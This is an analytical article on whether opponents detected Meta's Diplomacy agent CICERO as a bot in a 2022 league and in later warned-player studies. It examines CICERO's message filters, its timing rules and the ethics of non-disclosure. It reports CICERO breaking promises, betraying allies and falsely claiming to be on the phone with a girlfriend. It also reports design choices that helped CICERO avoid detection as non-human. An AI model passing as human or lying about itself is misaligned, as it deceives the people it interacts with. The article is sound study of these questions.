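# Did human Diplomacy players recognise CICERO as an AI?

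## What was CICERO and how did it talk to other players?

CICERO is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their pieces at the same time. In the late summer and autumn of 2022, Meta's researchers entered it in an online league, where the other players did not know that one of their opponents was a machine. CICERO wrote all its own messages in everyday English and finished with about twice the average score of the people it faced. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*.

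### The game and the league

Each player controls one of seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) on a map of Europe, and the game starts in 1901. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. The number of centres a power holds determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who gets 18 centres wins outright, though most games end before anyone does.

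A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. When two units contest a region, the one with more support takes it. If their support is equal, neither moves. A player acting alone therefore makes little progress against a competent neighbour and often needs support from another player's units. Players ask for that help in private one-to-one conversations before each spring and autumn turn. No agreement is binding, and because everyone submits orders simultaneously, a player learns whether an ally kept a promise only when it is too late to respond that turn.

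The league ran on webDiplomacy, a website for playing Diplomacy. According to MetaAI_Official, the account from which CICERO's developers answered questions on Reddit in December 2022, members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league. It drew both newcomers and people with good tournament records. CICERO played 40 games there between 19 August and 13 October 2022. These were blitz games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a whole game fitted into two hours. The developers had first aimed at games with 24 hours per turn. MetaAI_Official explained that they switched to blitz because one of those longer games can last for months and they could not have collected enough of them.

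Play stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Each player then scored a share of 100%, in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. An average player would get one seventh, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO averaged 25.8% and its 82 opponents 12.4%. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. These results don't show how much its messages contributed, and Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that CICERO relies on strategy and falls short as a communicator.

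*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) includes a list of scores that shows how many games each of the 82 opponents played with CICERO. Forty-five of them played with it more than once, filling 203 of the 240 opponent seats, and two played with it 11 times each. The other 37 played with it once. But the website hid usernames during play, so returning opponents could not use a name to connect one game with the next.

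### From a plan to a message

CICERO combines a planning system, which chooses moves, with a language model, which turns those plans into conversation. In an example from Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, the agent plays France and seeks England's help to enter Burgundy.

The planner begins by predicting what all seven players will do. A model trained on past human games makes an initial prediction from the board and CICERO's conversations. A player that relied on imitation alone would be easy to deceive. In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability, because in human games people usually send such thanks after a real agreement.

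To correct for this, the planner assumes that players also look after their own interests. It treats each player as choosing a policy π, meaning a probability for every available set of orders, so as to maximise

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, τ is the policy predicted by imitation, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much π differs from τ. A smaller λ lets the prediction move further from usual human play towards the strongest orders. After many rounds of adjustment, the planner has a forecast for every other player and picks the orders for CICERO that do best against those forecasts.

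CICERO uses this to choose an intent, the pair of planned moves on which it bases the message. Its own half is the set of orders it currently plans to submit. For the recipient's half, the planner picks the move that is best for CICERO from those that the other player might plausibly make and that people would plausibly discuss at that point. In the example, France moves to Burgundy and England supports it. Because CICERO's half was its real plan, its messages were largely honest when it sent them, although the plan could change afterwards and CICERO could leave things out.

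The language model then writes the message. It has 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022. It had already been trained on general internet text when the researchers trained it further on 40,408 webDiplomacy games containing 12.9 million messages between people. Its input includes the recent conversation, the board, past orders and the intent. If the intent is to move to Burgundy, the message might be "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

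Human players do not label their messages with the plans behind them, so the team had to add these labels, called intents, to the training data. For every message, a second model estimated which orders the sender and recipient would give if the conversation ended there. On a small hand-labelled test set, its answers contained the right orders 97% of the time. The language model could then learn from the labelled messages how people phrase a given plan. During games, the planner supplied the plan.

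Bakhtin and colleagues gave the model one position, with CICERO as England, and varied only the intent. When the plan was to land in Belgium, it asked France for support there. When the plan was to take Norway and let France have Belgium, it offered France support instead. Two expert players also rated messages from 126 situations, before any filtering. When the model had only the conversation as input, 62% of its messages fitted the board and 76% fitted the agent's plan. Adding the board and the intents raised these figures to 87% and 93%. The raters were co-authors who knew that a machine had written every message, but not which version had written it, so their scores are evidence of whether the messages made sense and much weaker evidence of whether they sounded human.

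The developers also shaped CICERO's style in two other ways. During training, the model saw a rating from 1 to 5 for the author of each message, and in the league the developers always set it to 5, the band for roughly the best fifth of players, so that CICERO copied the way strong players write. The first message of a game was harder, because there was no earlier conversation to continue and quality varied most. The team therefore inserted two messages by Diplomacy experts into the history, as though CICERO had already sent them to other powers. One of these samples, addressed to Turkey, describes an alliance with Austria as badly underrated because nobody expects it. The model imitated the samples' tone, and in a blind comparison of 121 pairs, participants preferred the opening written with such samples in 73% of cases.

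### What the filters removed

Without filters, the model made a lot of mistakes. It contradicted what CICERO had said earlier, referred to moves that had never happened and proposed impossible ones. CICERO sent roughly 130 messages a game, and a single absurd one could lose it an ally, so the researchers passed the model's messages through a series of filters before other players saw them.

The largest filter was a set of 16 classifiers trained to tell real human messages from spoiled ones. To make the spoiled messages, the team swapped place names, blanked out words and had a weaker model fill the gaps, or deleted part of the preceding conversation so that the reply no longer followed. Some classifiers specialised in known weak spots such as counting and negation. Any one of the 16 could reject a draft. Brown and colleagues report that the classifiers rejected about 53% of drafts in the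 league, so CICERO typically needed more than one attempt to produce a message. On a test set of 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of those that experts had marked as nonsense.

Other checks concerned strategy. One removed drafts that made CICERO's planned move look less likely, a sign that the message did not match the plan. It discarded about 19% of messages in live games. Another estimated how each of eight drafts would change the recipient's behaviour and, when the stakes were high enough, dropped the worst three. This helped stop CICERO from telling players that it planned to attack them.

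Simple rules also limited what CICERO could send. It could not repeat a message word for word within a turn, or open a turn's conversation with a message under 20 characters. The team blocked a list of roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". People on webDiplomacy chat about their lives, their other games and faults in the website, and the model had learned to do the same by making things up. The team said the list was meant to reduce these inventions. It must also have kept CICERO off some topics that could have exposed it to a curious opponent, but it stopped only ten of 1,330 raw drafts sampled from the first 15 league games.

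Errors still got past the filters, as in one exchange that Brown and colleagues print. CICERO, playing Austria, asks Italy to move one army out of Venice and another in. Italy replies that this is already the plan. Later CICERO says it is "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asks whether Italy means to hold there. Italy protests that Austria suggested the move, but adds that Venice will hold, and CICERO cheerfully replies that all is well. A person reading these messages with any care would wonder who was sending them. However, the person playing Italy was an author of the paper and knew it was CICERO, so the exchange doesn't show how an unsuspecting player would have reacted.

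Limited memory made such contradictions more likely. MetaAI_Official acknowledged that the language model could process only a fixed amount of text, usually the last few turns of conversation, so an opponent could remember a promise that was no longer in CICERO's input.

### Timing, and how much of the design was disguise

A separate model, the scheduler, decided when CICERO should send messages. It had learned from human games how long players wait before writing to a particular person and when they don't write at all. The researchers found that this led CICERO to send too few messages, since the top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many per turn as the average. They therefore added rules, such as having CICERO try to write to every player at the start of each turn in the first two game years.

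The scheduler's waiting times did not work. The webDiplomacy records did not show when turns began or ended, and the model often scheduled messages for the last moments of a turn or after the deadline. In the league, the team used it only to decide whether CICERO should write. CICERO then sent the message after 15 seconds or when it had finished planning and writing, whichever was later. Generating a message took 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the length of the conversation and the number of units involved. To keep that pace in six simultaneous conversations, the developers gave each conversation its own machine.

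The developers justify the intents, the expert openings and nearly all the filters as ways to write better messages and keep allies, and these features mostly weren't a disguise. But seeming human and keeping allies are hard to separate in Diplomacy, because players cooperate with those they find sensible and pleasant to deal with. Meta AI said that an agent that does not "talk like a real person" will find nobody willing to work with it.

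In a few places the developers connect a design choice with detection. Brown and colleagues warn that "an unnatural cadence of messages may reveal the agent's status as a non-human", and give this as one reason not to write too often. The 15-second rule is weaker evidence of concealment, because they describe it as a workaround for the missed deadlines. A fixed minimum delay is, if anything, less lifelike than the human waiting times it replaced, though the varying computing time would have blurred the pattern. When asked why they had never tried a plain language model without intents against people, the developers answered as MetaAI_Official that it would probably frustrate players and be "quickly detected as an AI".

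Games with day-long turns would have required more deliberate steps to disguise CICERO. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert and co-author, spoke of "anti-weirdness" steps for that format, because an opponent who answers within five minutes at any hour of the day or night "would not feel right at all". Blitz games avoided this problem, since everybody answers quickly for two hours and then leaves. The chat after a game was still a problem, because players like to go over what happened. Goff recalled that the team discussed having a person write CICERO's part but decided against it because it would have been faking.

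## How do we know that its opponents rarely suspected a bot?

The evidence comes almost entirely from chat. Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message sent during a game "indicated that players believed that they were playing with an AI agent". After one game, a player wrote in the chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but other players in the league did not detect CICERO as a result. On this basis, the researchers state that CICERO "passed as a human player" for 40 games with 82 people.

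That conclusion goes further than the observation, because players who doubt an opponent may not say so in chat. Bakhtin and colleagues also don't explain whose conversations they checked or how they looked for suspicion, for instance whether somebody read every conversation or searched for words such as "bot". Negotiation is private, so CICERO received only the messages addressed to it. If CICERO was playing Austria, a player with doubts about Austria might well raise them with Italy. The researchers would have missed this if they examined only CICERO's own conversations.

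It would also help to know how often human players accused each other of being bots, but Bakhtin and colleagues give no such figure. If nobody ever called a clumsy human opponent a bot, the lack of accusations against CICERO would mean less, because players may not have been in the habit of making them.

### What the players knew

webDiplomacy told its users in a general notice that it took part in AI research and that some game modes let them play against AI agents. Nobody told the league's players that a particular game included one. Brown and colleagues don't report how many of them had read the notice or connected it with the league.

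The researchers had two reasons for not disclosing that CICERO was a bot. They wanted to test how well it could pass as a human in a "blind" setting, and they cite earlier work by Burden, Savin-Baden and Bhakta on covert versions of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell it from a person in a text conversation. They also thought that disclosure would make it hard to measure CICERO's playing strength fairly. People behave differently towards a conversational agent when they know what it is, and Diplomacy players might have hunted for the bot and then favoured or shunned it. The team had seen signs of this in its earlier experiments with No-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. Several players commented that they had tried to identify the agent to attack it, though often they couldn't tell it from the others.

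After the experiments ended, the team told all participants that they had played with an AI agent, asked for their consent to publish the conversations, and gave them ways to contact the researchers. Because the team waited until then, a player who met CICERO in August could have played it again in October without knowing it was an AI.

The league was therefore close to a covert test, in which people do not know that a machine may be present. In an announced test, people know that a machine is or may be there and try to identify it. Every participant gives an answer, so researchers can count both the machines that people miss and the humans they wrongly accuse. But asking people to identify a machine makes them look for signs they would otherwise ignore. A covert test avoids this problem and is closer to how someone would meet an undisclosed bot online, but most participants never give an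 answer, and researchers have to work out what their silence means.

### Did Meta ask the players?

To interpret the players' silence, the researchers could have asked all 82 of them, before telling them about CICERO, whether any opponent had seemed odd. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who later ran their own games with CICERO, write that the original team did ask players after the fact "if any opponents were a computer". Neither Bakhtin and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues, who describe the disclosure in more detail, mention such a question or report any answers or response rate.

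Wongkamjan and colleagues cite only the original paper for their statement, so they may have been thinking of the messages in which the team disclosed CICERO and asked for consent. They may also know of an unpublished survey by the team, since they thank Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, for his insights into its communication. Such a survey could be better evidence than the chat, but a lot would depend on when the players answered, because some people who learn that an opponent was a machine will remember having suspected it all along. Without published answers, the chat is the only evidence about the group as a whole.

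### How much of CICERO each player saw

Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO sent 5,277 messages in the league, or about 22 for each of the 240 opponent seats (one seat is one human player in one game). A full game has 16 negotiation turns (spring and autumn for eight years), so this is about 1.4 messages per opponent per turn. They count 292 messages sent and received by CICERO per game, or about 49 per opponent.

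Players had little conversation with CICERO to judge it by. Sixteen five-minute turns add up to 80 minutes, which each player had to divide between six conversations while also planning moves. An even split would leave about 13 minutes per game for talking to CICERO.

Some players had much less contact with CICERO than others. Its messages tended to be longer in the first two game years, and after that it no longer followed its rule of writing to everyone, so an ally or neighbour probably heard from it far more often than a distant power did. Weak players may also have had less time with it. Fourteen of the 82 players averaged a score of zero, which means they either lost all their centres or played in games that someone else won outright.

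Repeat players had the best chance of noticing something. Adding up the games in Brown and colleagues' list of scores shows that 18 people played at least five games with CICERO and filled 129 of the 240 seats. At the average rate of about 22 messages per game, they would have received roughly 160 each. The lack of suspicion from these players is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of suspicion from the 37 people who met CICERO once. But usernames were hidden, so someone who played CICERO 11 times may have thought they had faced 11 different opponents, each slightly odd.

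### What the silence can show

It is possible to calculate how much suspicion could have existed without anyone mentioning it. Let s be the share of players who suspected that CICERO was a bot, and r the share of those suspicious players who would say so in a message during a game. The chance that a given player voices a suspicion is then s × r, and the chance that none of the 82 does is

(1 − s × r)^82

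If each player had more than about a 3.6% chance of suspecting CICERO and saying so (s × r), there would be less than a 5% chance that nobody voiced suspicion. That is a fairly tight limit on voiced suspicion. The limit on private suspicion is much looser, because it depends on r, the chance that a player who suspected CICERO would say so, and nobody has measured r.

| Share of suspicious players who would say so (r) | Most who could have suspected (s) | Number out of 82 |
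|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% | 3 |
| 50% | 7% | 6 |
| 25% | 14% | 12 |
| 10% | 36% | 29 |

These are upper limits, so the real numbers could be far lower. If the remark after the game counts as one voiced suspicion among 82 players, the limit on s × r rises modestly, from 3.6% to about 5.7%.

The calculation also assumes that players decided independently whether to speak, which is doubtful. In the Reddit session, MetaAI_Official credited Markus, a team member with close ties to the online Diplomacy community, with getting people to play lots of games. Players who knew each other could have discussed their suspicions away from the website, where the researchers would not have seen it. If the 82 players provided only as much information as 40 independent ones, the limit on s × r would double to about 7%. If r were 10%, more than two thirds of the players could then have suspected CICERO.

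In the same Reddit thread, one of CICERO's opponents recalled that some of the players had been involved in "the playtesting and design side", but did not make clear whether that meant CICERO or the league's own format. Any player who already knew about the bot would have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to how human it seemed.

The size of r is a matter of judgement. Players who spot a bot could gain by telling others, since a warning could unite the table against it, and the No-press players who wanted to attack the agent show that people do think this way. But a five-minute turn leaves little time for speculation, a false accusation could offend an ally, and a player might prefer to exploit a bot quietly.

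Few players were likely to have been confident that they had found a bot, because someone who felt nearly certain and met CICERO in several games would probably have told somebody. Passing doubts are harder to rule out, since a sizeable minority could have had them without writing them down.

### One opponent's account

Claes de Graaff, a chemist living in the Netherlands, played against CICERO without knowing that it was a bot. He had played Diplomacy for nearly ten years, online and face to face, when he entered an online tournament at the end of August 2022. CICERO won it under the name "Franz Broseph", and de Graaff finished fifth. He learned several weeks later that the winner was a bot. "I was flabbergasted," he told the reporter Cade Metz, in a 2023 New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He called CICERO "genuine" and "lifelike", and said that it could read his texts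 and make plans that helped them both.

His account is useful because he says what he believed at the time, which we can't learn from the chat, and because he had many human opponents to compare CICERO with. But he is one of 82 players, and he spoke after the disclosure, to a journalist covering machines that seem human. We can't tell from his account how typical he was.

De Graaff also said that CICERO lied to him and betrayed him, "like top players frequently do". This suggests that contradictory messages might not expose a machine in Diplomacy, because players can assume that an opponent who says one thing and does another was lying. To explain why CICERO's mistakes raised so little suspicion, Bakhtin and colleagues point instead to the time pressure and to the fact that people occasionally make similar mistakes.

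They also expect games with longer negotiation periods to be harder for an AI agent, because players discuss their plans in greater detail. Metz writes that de Graaff "might well have realized it was a bot" if each round had been a little longer. This is plausible, but Metz does not attribute the idea to de Graaff, and the league could not test it because every game used the same short turns. The date may also have helped CICERO, because its last league game was in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had much experience chatting with a fluent machine.

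### Can outsiders check the chat?

Readers can check part of the claim that opponents rarely suspected a bot, because Meta published files from CICERO's games along with its code. According to the guide in *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of the code repository, the files include only conversations with players who consented to their release. The guide doesn't say how many players agreed or how many messages the files contain, so it is unclear how much of the chat is missing.

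When Meta announced CICERO, it invited researchers to submit proposals for access to data. Wongkamjan and colleagues thank the company for access to more than 40,000 webDiplomacy games. CICERO learned to write from the same number of human games, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone outside Meta has received the unreleased league conversations. Brown and colleagues had ruled out publishing webDiplomacy's messages because they could contain personal information.

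*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, includes messages from the transcript of game 438141, in which CICERO played France. The survey mainly concerns broken promises, but its examples also show how people spoke to CICERO. In one game, the player controlling Russia had a non-aggression agreement with CICERO, which was playing Austria, and later asked why it had betrayed them. In another case, a player asked CICERO where it had been when it returned from an absence, and it made up an answer involving a girlfriend.

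Exchanges like these are more informative than silence. The player who asked where CICERO had been seems to have assumed that it had been away doing something else. However, there are only a few such exchanges, and they were chosen for the survey to illustrate deception, so they can't show what most opponents thought.

Anyone can search the released files for a voiced suspicion that Meta's researchers overlooked, and one clear example from a game would disprove their claim. Finding none would not confirm it, because the files cover only players who gave consent, and they may differ from the rest. Players who were embarrassed at being deceived or angry about the experiment might have refused. Meta could make the claim easier to assess, without publishing more private messages, by stating how many of the 240 opponent seats the files cover and how its researchers searched the remaining conversations.

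## Could players pick out CICERO once they knew a bot was present?

Players who knew they were facing CICERO could probably tell it apart from people to some extent. But the main published score for this is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the opponents in those games were bots.

### Hunting for a bot that couldn't write

Meta had already run games of No-press Diplomacy in which people knew that a bot was present, though they could judge it only by its moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one bot and six humans, all anonymous, and turns lasted five minutes. The organisers told players that every game included an AI agent, but not which power it controlled. Anyone who had read the sign-up notice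 on webDiplomacy's forum, *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, also knew that Meta wanted to evaluate its latest no-press bot.

Noam Brown, a Meta research scientist who worked on both projects, described an experiment of this kind in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. He said that players wanted to eliminate the bot but had "a lot of trouble" finding it, and that the bot came first. Brown doesn't name the tournament, but the set-up and result match those of the 200-game tournament.

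Neither Brown nor the supplement to the CICERO paper gives a success rate, so players may or may not have done better than the one-in-six chance of picking the bot at random from six opponents. The scores offer some indirect evidence, because a bot that humans regularly found and joined forces against would have scored well below the average of 14.3%. Two versions of Diplodocus, the bot that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues introduced, averaged 26% and 27%. Even DORA, which learned without any human games and whose moves were less like a person's, averaged 13%.

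Messages would have given the players hunting for a bot much more evidence. According to Popular Science, Brown's team didn't tell players about CICERO because it knew the bot wasn't ready to pass a Turing test if people could question it in natural language. The wording is the reporter's, and this reason is blunter than the two the team gave in its paper. If the report is accurate, the developers thought CICERO's ability to pass as human depended on nobody looking for a bot.

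### Twenty-four games with a warning

Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran the kind of test that Meta had avoided, telling players in advance that they would be playing with a computer. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Across the 24 games, humans filled 69 of the 168 seats, with two to four in each game, and copies of CICERO filled the other 99. A typical game had 14 turns with ten minutes of negotiation each, twice as long as the turns in Meta's league.

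In addition to normal play, players entered their planned orders before each negotiation. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed whether each opponent was human.

The researchers scored these guesses turn by turn with F1, which combines two measures. If the aim is to find bots, precision is the share of "bot" labels that are right, and recall is the share of bots that players find:

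F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against CICERO for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans can "reliably (but not perfectly)" identify the bot, and that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents may exist.

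### How good is a score of 0.81?

A player could have scored about 0.81 just by calling everyone a bot. In a game with *h* humans, each of them faced *h* − 1 other humans and 7 − *h* bots. The totals don't determine how many games had two, three or four humans, but in every combination that gives 69 humans in 24 games, bots made up between 63% and 68% of the opponents that humans had to judge.

A player who calls everyone a bot finds all the bots, so recall is 1. Precision is simply the share of bots, *p*. The score is therefore

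F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

which comes to between 0.78 and 0.81.

This calculation treats "bot" as the positive class, the label that precision and recall refer to. The choice makes a large difference to the scores, as three ways of answering without skill show.

| How the player labels opponents | F1 if "bot" is the positive class | F1 if "human" is the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each one | 0.56–0.58 | 0.39–0.42 |
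| Calls everyone a bot | 0.78–0.81 | 0 |
| Calls everyone human | 0 | 0.48–0.54 |

If "human" was the positive class, 0.81 is an impressive result. If "bot" was, the players' starting score was what random guessing would produce, and their final score was what labelling everyone a bot would produce. The whole rise could then have come from players answering "bot" more often as the game went on, without getting any better at telling CICERO from a person.

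The second reading is more likely, because the caption to the chart of F1 scores describes players identifying others "as Cicero". But Wongkamjan and colleagues don't state the positive class in the paper or its appendix, so this can't be confirmed from what they wrote. They also don't explain how they averaged the scores, although this matters less. Averaging player by player would put the score for calling everyone a bot between 0.76 and 0.81. They don't say whether players knew how many bots were in each game, either. Players who knew that bots were in the majority had good reason to answer "bot" when unsure.

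The missing figure is how often players mistook a human for a bot. Suppose that 65% of opponents were bots and that precision and recall were both 0.81. Players would then have identified about four in five of the bots but also called about 35% of the humans bots. That would show some skill, but players with no skill could get about the same F1 score.

The higher scores of returning players are ambiguous for the same reason. These players may have learned to recognise CICERO's habits, or they may just have learned that bots held most of the seats.

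Players had mixed views of their ability to identify bots. In a survey with 42 responses, 12 agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs", 14 disagreed and 16 chose the middle option. But even someone who usually found three bots out of four should disagree with that statement.

### How players treated CICERO

Players' behaviour towards CICERO is better evidence that they could tell the difference, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers calculated F1. Players said they had lied in 273 messages to CICERO and 45 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all 7,395 messages that humans sent, which gives rates of 3.7% and 0.6%. But humans sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO (5,151) as to each other (2,276), so they had more opportunities to lie to it. Dividing by these numbers instead gives rates of 5.3% and 2.0%, so a message to CICERO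 was about 2.7 times as likely to be a lie. The gap is still clear, though smaller than the sixfold one in the paper.

Players who had no idea which opponents were bots would have had little reason to treat them so differently. According to the researchers, people lied to CICERO strategically because they believed it doesn't hold grudges. Lee (2024) writes in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a University of Southern California news article, that humans lied more to CICERO once they recognised it as an AI. The published figures don't show that sequence, because they group messages by whether the recipient was actually a human or an AI, not by what the sender believed at the time. Some of the extra lies may also have been unrelated to recognition, since CICERO won 20 of the 24 games and players have good reason to deceive whoever is ahead.

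Humans also followed CICERO's suggestions less often than they followed each other's. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move and had not been planning it before the negotiation. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and CICERO in 10.9%. Players may have discounted advice they thought came from a bot, or CICERO's advice may have been less convincing.

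Players also trusted CICERO less, marking 14.4% of the messages they received from it as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from humans. Yet CICERO seems to have broken commitments less often than people did. When the researchers used software to compare messages with moves, they found broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to humans and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the cases that the software flagged in a test sample were real. The players' judgement was also poor, since only five of the 162 messages from other humans that they marked as lies were actually lies.

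Many of the messages from CICERO that players marked as lies may just have been muddled. Players had to label each incoming message as either true or a lie, so they had no suitable label for one that made no sense. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee that CICERO's messages over a game are "garbage" if you pay attention to them, because it repeats things that Diplomacy players have said before. Players who had already decided that an opponent was a bot may also have been quicker to distrust it.

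This behaviour makes it plausible that a warning helps people notice CICERO, but it doesn't show that they can do so "reliably". The F1 scores can't show that either unless the researchers explain how they calculated them.

### Why did nobody seem to notice in 2022?

Meta's researchers suggested two explanations, time pressure and the fact that humans make similar mistakes, but tested neither. The later games differed from the 2022 league in several ways, so they can't isolate the cause, but they make some explanations more likely than others.

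| | No-press tournament | CICERO's 2022 league | CICERO with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots per game | 1 | 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Players knew that a bot was in their game | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minutes per turn | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Messages from bots to each human, per game | None | About 22 | About 100 |

In the later games, each copy of CICERO sent each human about 25 to 27 messages, only slightly more than in the league, so the small number of messages between each pair of players does not explain much by itself. But each human faced about four copies at once and therefore saw far more of CICERO's writing in a single game. Players could notice that several opponents had the same habits and compare them with the humans at the table. In the league, players met one copy at a time and could not easily connect it with the CICERO of an earlier game.

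The number of messages CICERO sent may have been a clue. In the later games, it sent each human about one and a half times as many messages as another human did, perhaps because the humans were busy labelling theirs. In the league, by contrast, CICERO received about 27 messages per game from each opponent, judging by the totals Bakhtin and colleagues report. That was more than it sent, so it probably did not seem unusually talkative.

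A warning also changes how people interpret an odd message. Suppose CICERO is twice as likely as a human to send a message that seems wrong to the reader. This is roughly the ratio between the two rates of suspected lies, but it is only an illustration, because the players who marked those lies already knew about the bots. By Bayes' rule, one such message doubles the odds that the sender is a bot. If a player initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the sender is a bot, the message raises it to about 2%, and a careless or dishonest human is still a much more likely explanation. If the player knows that one of six opponents is a bot, the probability rises from 17% to 29%. If 65% of opponents are bots, it rises to 79%.

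Meta's point about human mistakes is therefore most convincing when combined with the lack of a warning. Players in the league could attribute CICERO's errors to ordinary human mistakes and had no particular reason to suspect a bot. Some may have known about Meta's bots, since the company had recruited people for its No-press tournament through the same website. But those bots never wrote messages, so a player who had heard of them could easily have taken a fluent message as a sign that the sender was human.

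Knowing that a bot was present wasn't always enough to identify it. Players in the No-press tournament were looking for the bot but often missed it, with only moves to judge by. The later players had been warned and could also talk to the other players, and they had to judge every message they received. League players didn't have to do this, so they could more easily skim past a contradiction.

Time pressure probably helped CICERO as well, but the evidence is weak. Over a typical game, the later players had about 23 minutes per opponent, compared with 13 in the league, although labelling messages took up some of that time. After the first ten-minute turn, their guesses scored no better than coin tosses when "bot" was treated as the positive class. This is consistent with one short negotiation not being enough to expose CICERO. However, Wongkamjan and colleagues did not compare turn lengths,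 and they list this among the questions still to be tested.

The effect of later familiarity with chatbots is the hardest to judge. Players in the later games had probably used chatbots more than those in the league. They also came from Diplomacy forums, where many people would have heard of CICERO. But Brown's team expected CICERO to fail under questioning before ChatGPT was available, which suggests that its weaknesses were noticeable without experience of chatbots. The later games test this expectation only indirectly, because Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report whether players questioned their opponents to identify the bots.

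## What does the case show about AI systems passing as people?

The league games are good evidence that people can fail to challenge a flawed AI system when they have no reason to look for one. They are weaker evidence that CICERO was convincing, because its opponents never had to decide whether it was human.

"Passing as a person" can mean that people fail to recognise an AI system, that its operator lets them assume it is human, or that it makes false statements about being human. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a bank's chatbot could be clearly labelled as an AI and still claim to have grown up in Leeds, and people could recognise an unlabelled one by its clumsy replies.

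CICERO's record of passing as human is good but incomplete. Nobody voiced a suspicion during a game, but we don't know what players privately believed. Meta's role is much clearer, because it let players assume that all their opponents were human until the experiments were over. webDiplomacy's general notice that certain game modes included AI agents hardly changes this, and may even have suggested that the other modes did not. There is also one well-documented example of CICERO itself making a false statement about being human.

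### The girlfriend message

In 2022 Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's lead developers, posted on Twitter that the team's infrastructure had gone down for ten minutes and that CICERO, playing France, had explained its absence. *AI Deception* cites her post and reproduces the exchange, in which a human player asked where CICERO had been and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The message is genuine, but it may not come from one of the 40 league games. *AI Deception* gives a game number for some of its other examples, but not for this one. The developers also played test games with CICERO, so the person who asked could have known it was an AI.

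*AI Deception* calls the reply a bald-faced lie and suggests it may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it more. But the survey defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and one excuse after one outage isn't systematic. There is also no sign that CICERO's planner chose the excuse to gain an advantage, since it planned moves and had no representation of a girlfriend. More likely, the language model had learned from millions of human messages how people explain being away.

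The message still implied to the reader that the sender had a phone, a partner and a life outside the game. Meta's main method for keeping CICERO honest was to tie its messages to its planned moves, but this didn't make its statements about itself true. The list of blocked phrases was supposed to reduce invented personal details, but it missed this one.

Meta's silence about what CICERO was also made false statements more likely. When an operator hides that a system is an AI, the system can't answer an ordinary question such as "where were you?" fully and honestly without revealing what it is, so it has to dodge the question or make something up.

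### Should Meta have told the players?

Meta's best argument for not telling players that CICERO was an AI is that it wanted a fair test of CICERO's playing strength. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* cites research by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated more with bots that did not disclose what they were. The same could have been true in Diplomacy, which also depends on cooperation.

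The stakes were also low. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that any manipulation through CICERO's intents was limited to plans in a board game, and Diplomacy players expect others to lie to them. Meta told all the players afterwards that they had played with an AI, and published conversations only with the players' consent.

Players could refuse to have their messages published, but that consent came too late to cover taking part. By then they had spent up to 480 hours between them, the total if all six opponents stayed for the whole of each two-hour game. Accepting that an opponent may lie during a game is also different from agreeing to take part in an experiment with a machine.

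Meta's bots also did well when players knew about them, which weakens the fair-trial argument. Diplodocus scored well above average in the No-press tournament. CICERO later won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with a warning to players. Its copies would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Both comparisons are imperfect, since the No-press players often couldn't identify the bot and copies of CICERO may have worked unusually well together. Still, they suggest that Meta could have measured playing strength without keeping the bot secret.

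Meta's other aim, to see whether CICERO could pass among unsuspecting people, did require withholding some information, but Meta could have withheld less. It could have stated on the sign-up page that one game in ten would include a single bot, without saying which games. Everyone would then have agreed to the possibility in advance, and the chance that any particular opponent was a bot would have been one in 60, or 1.7%, which is probably too low to make looking for it worthwhile. However, 40 games with CICERO would have required a league of 400 games, and even a small warning might have made some players more alert.

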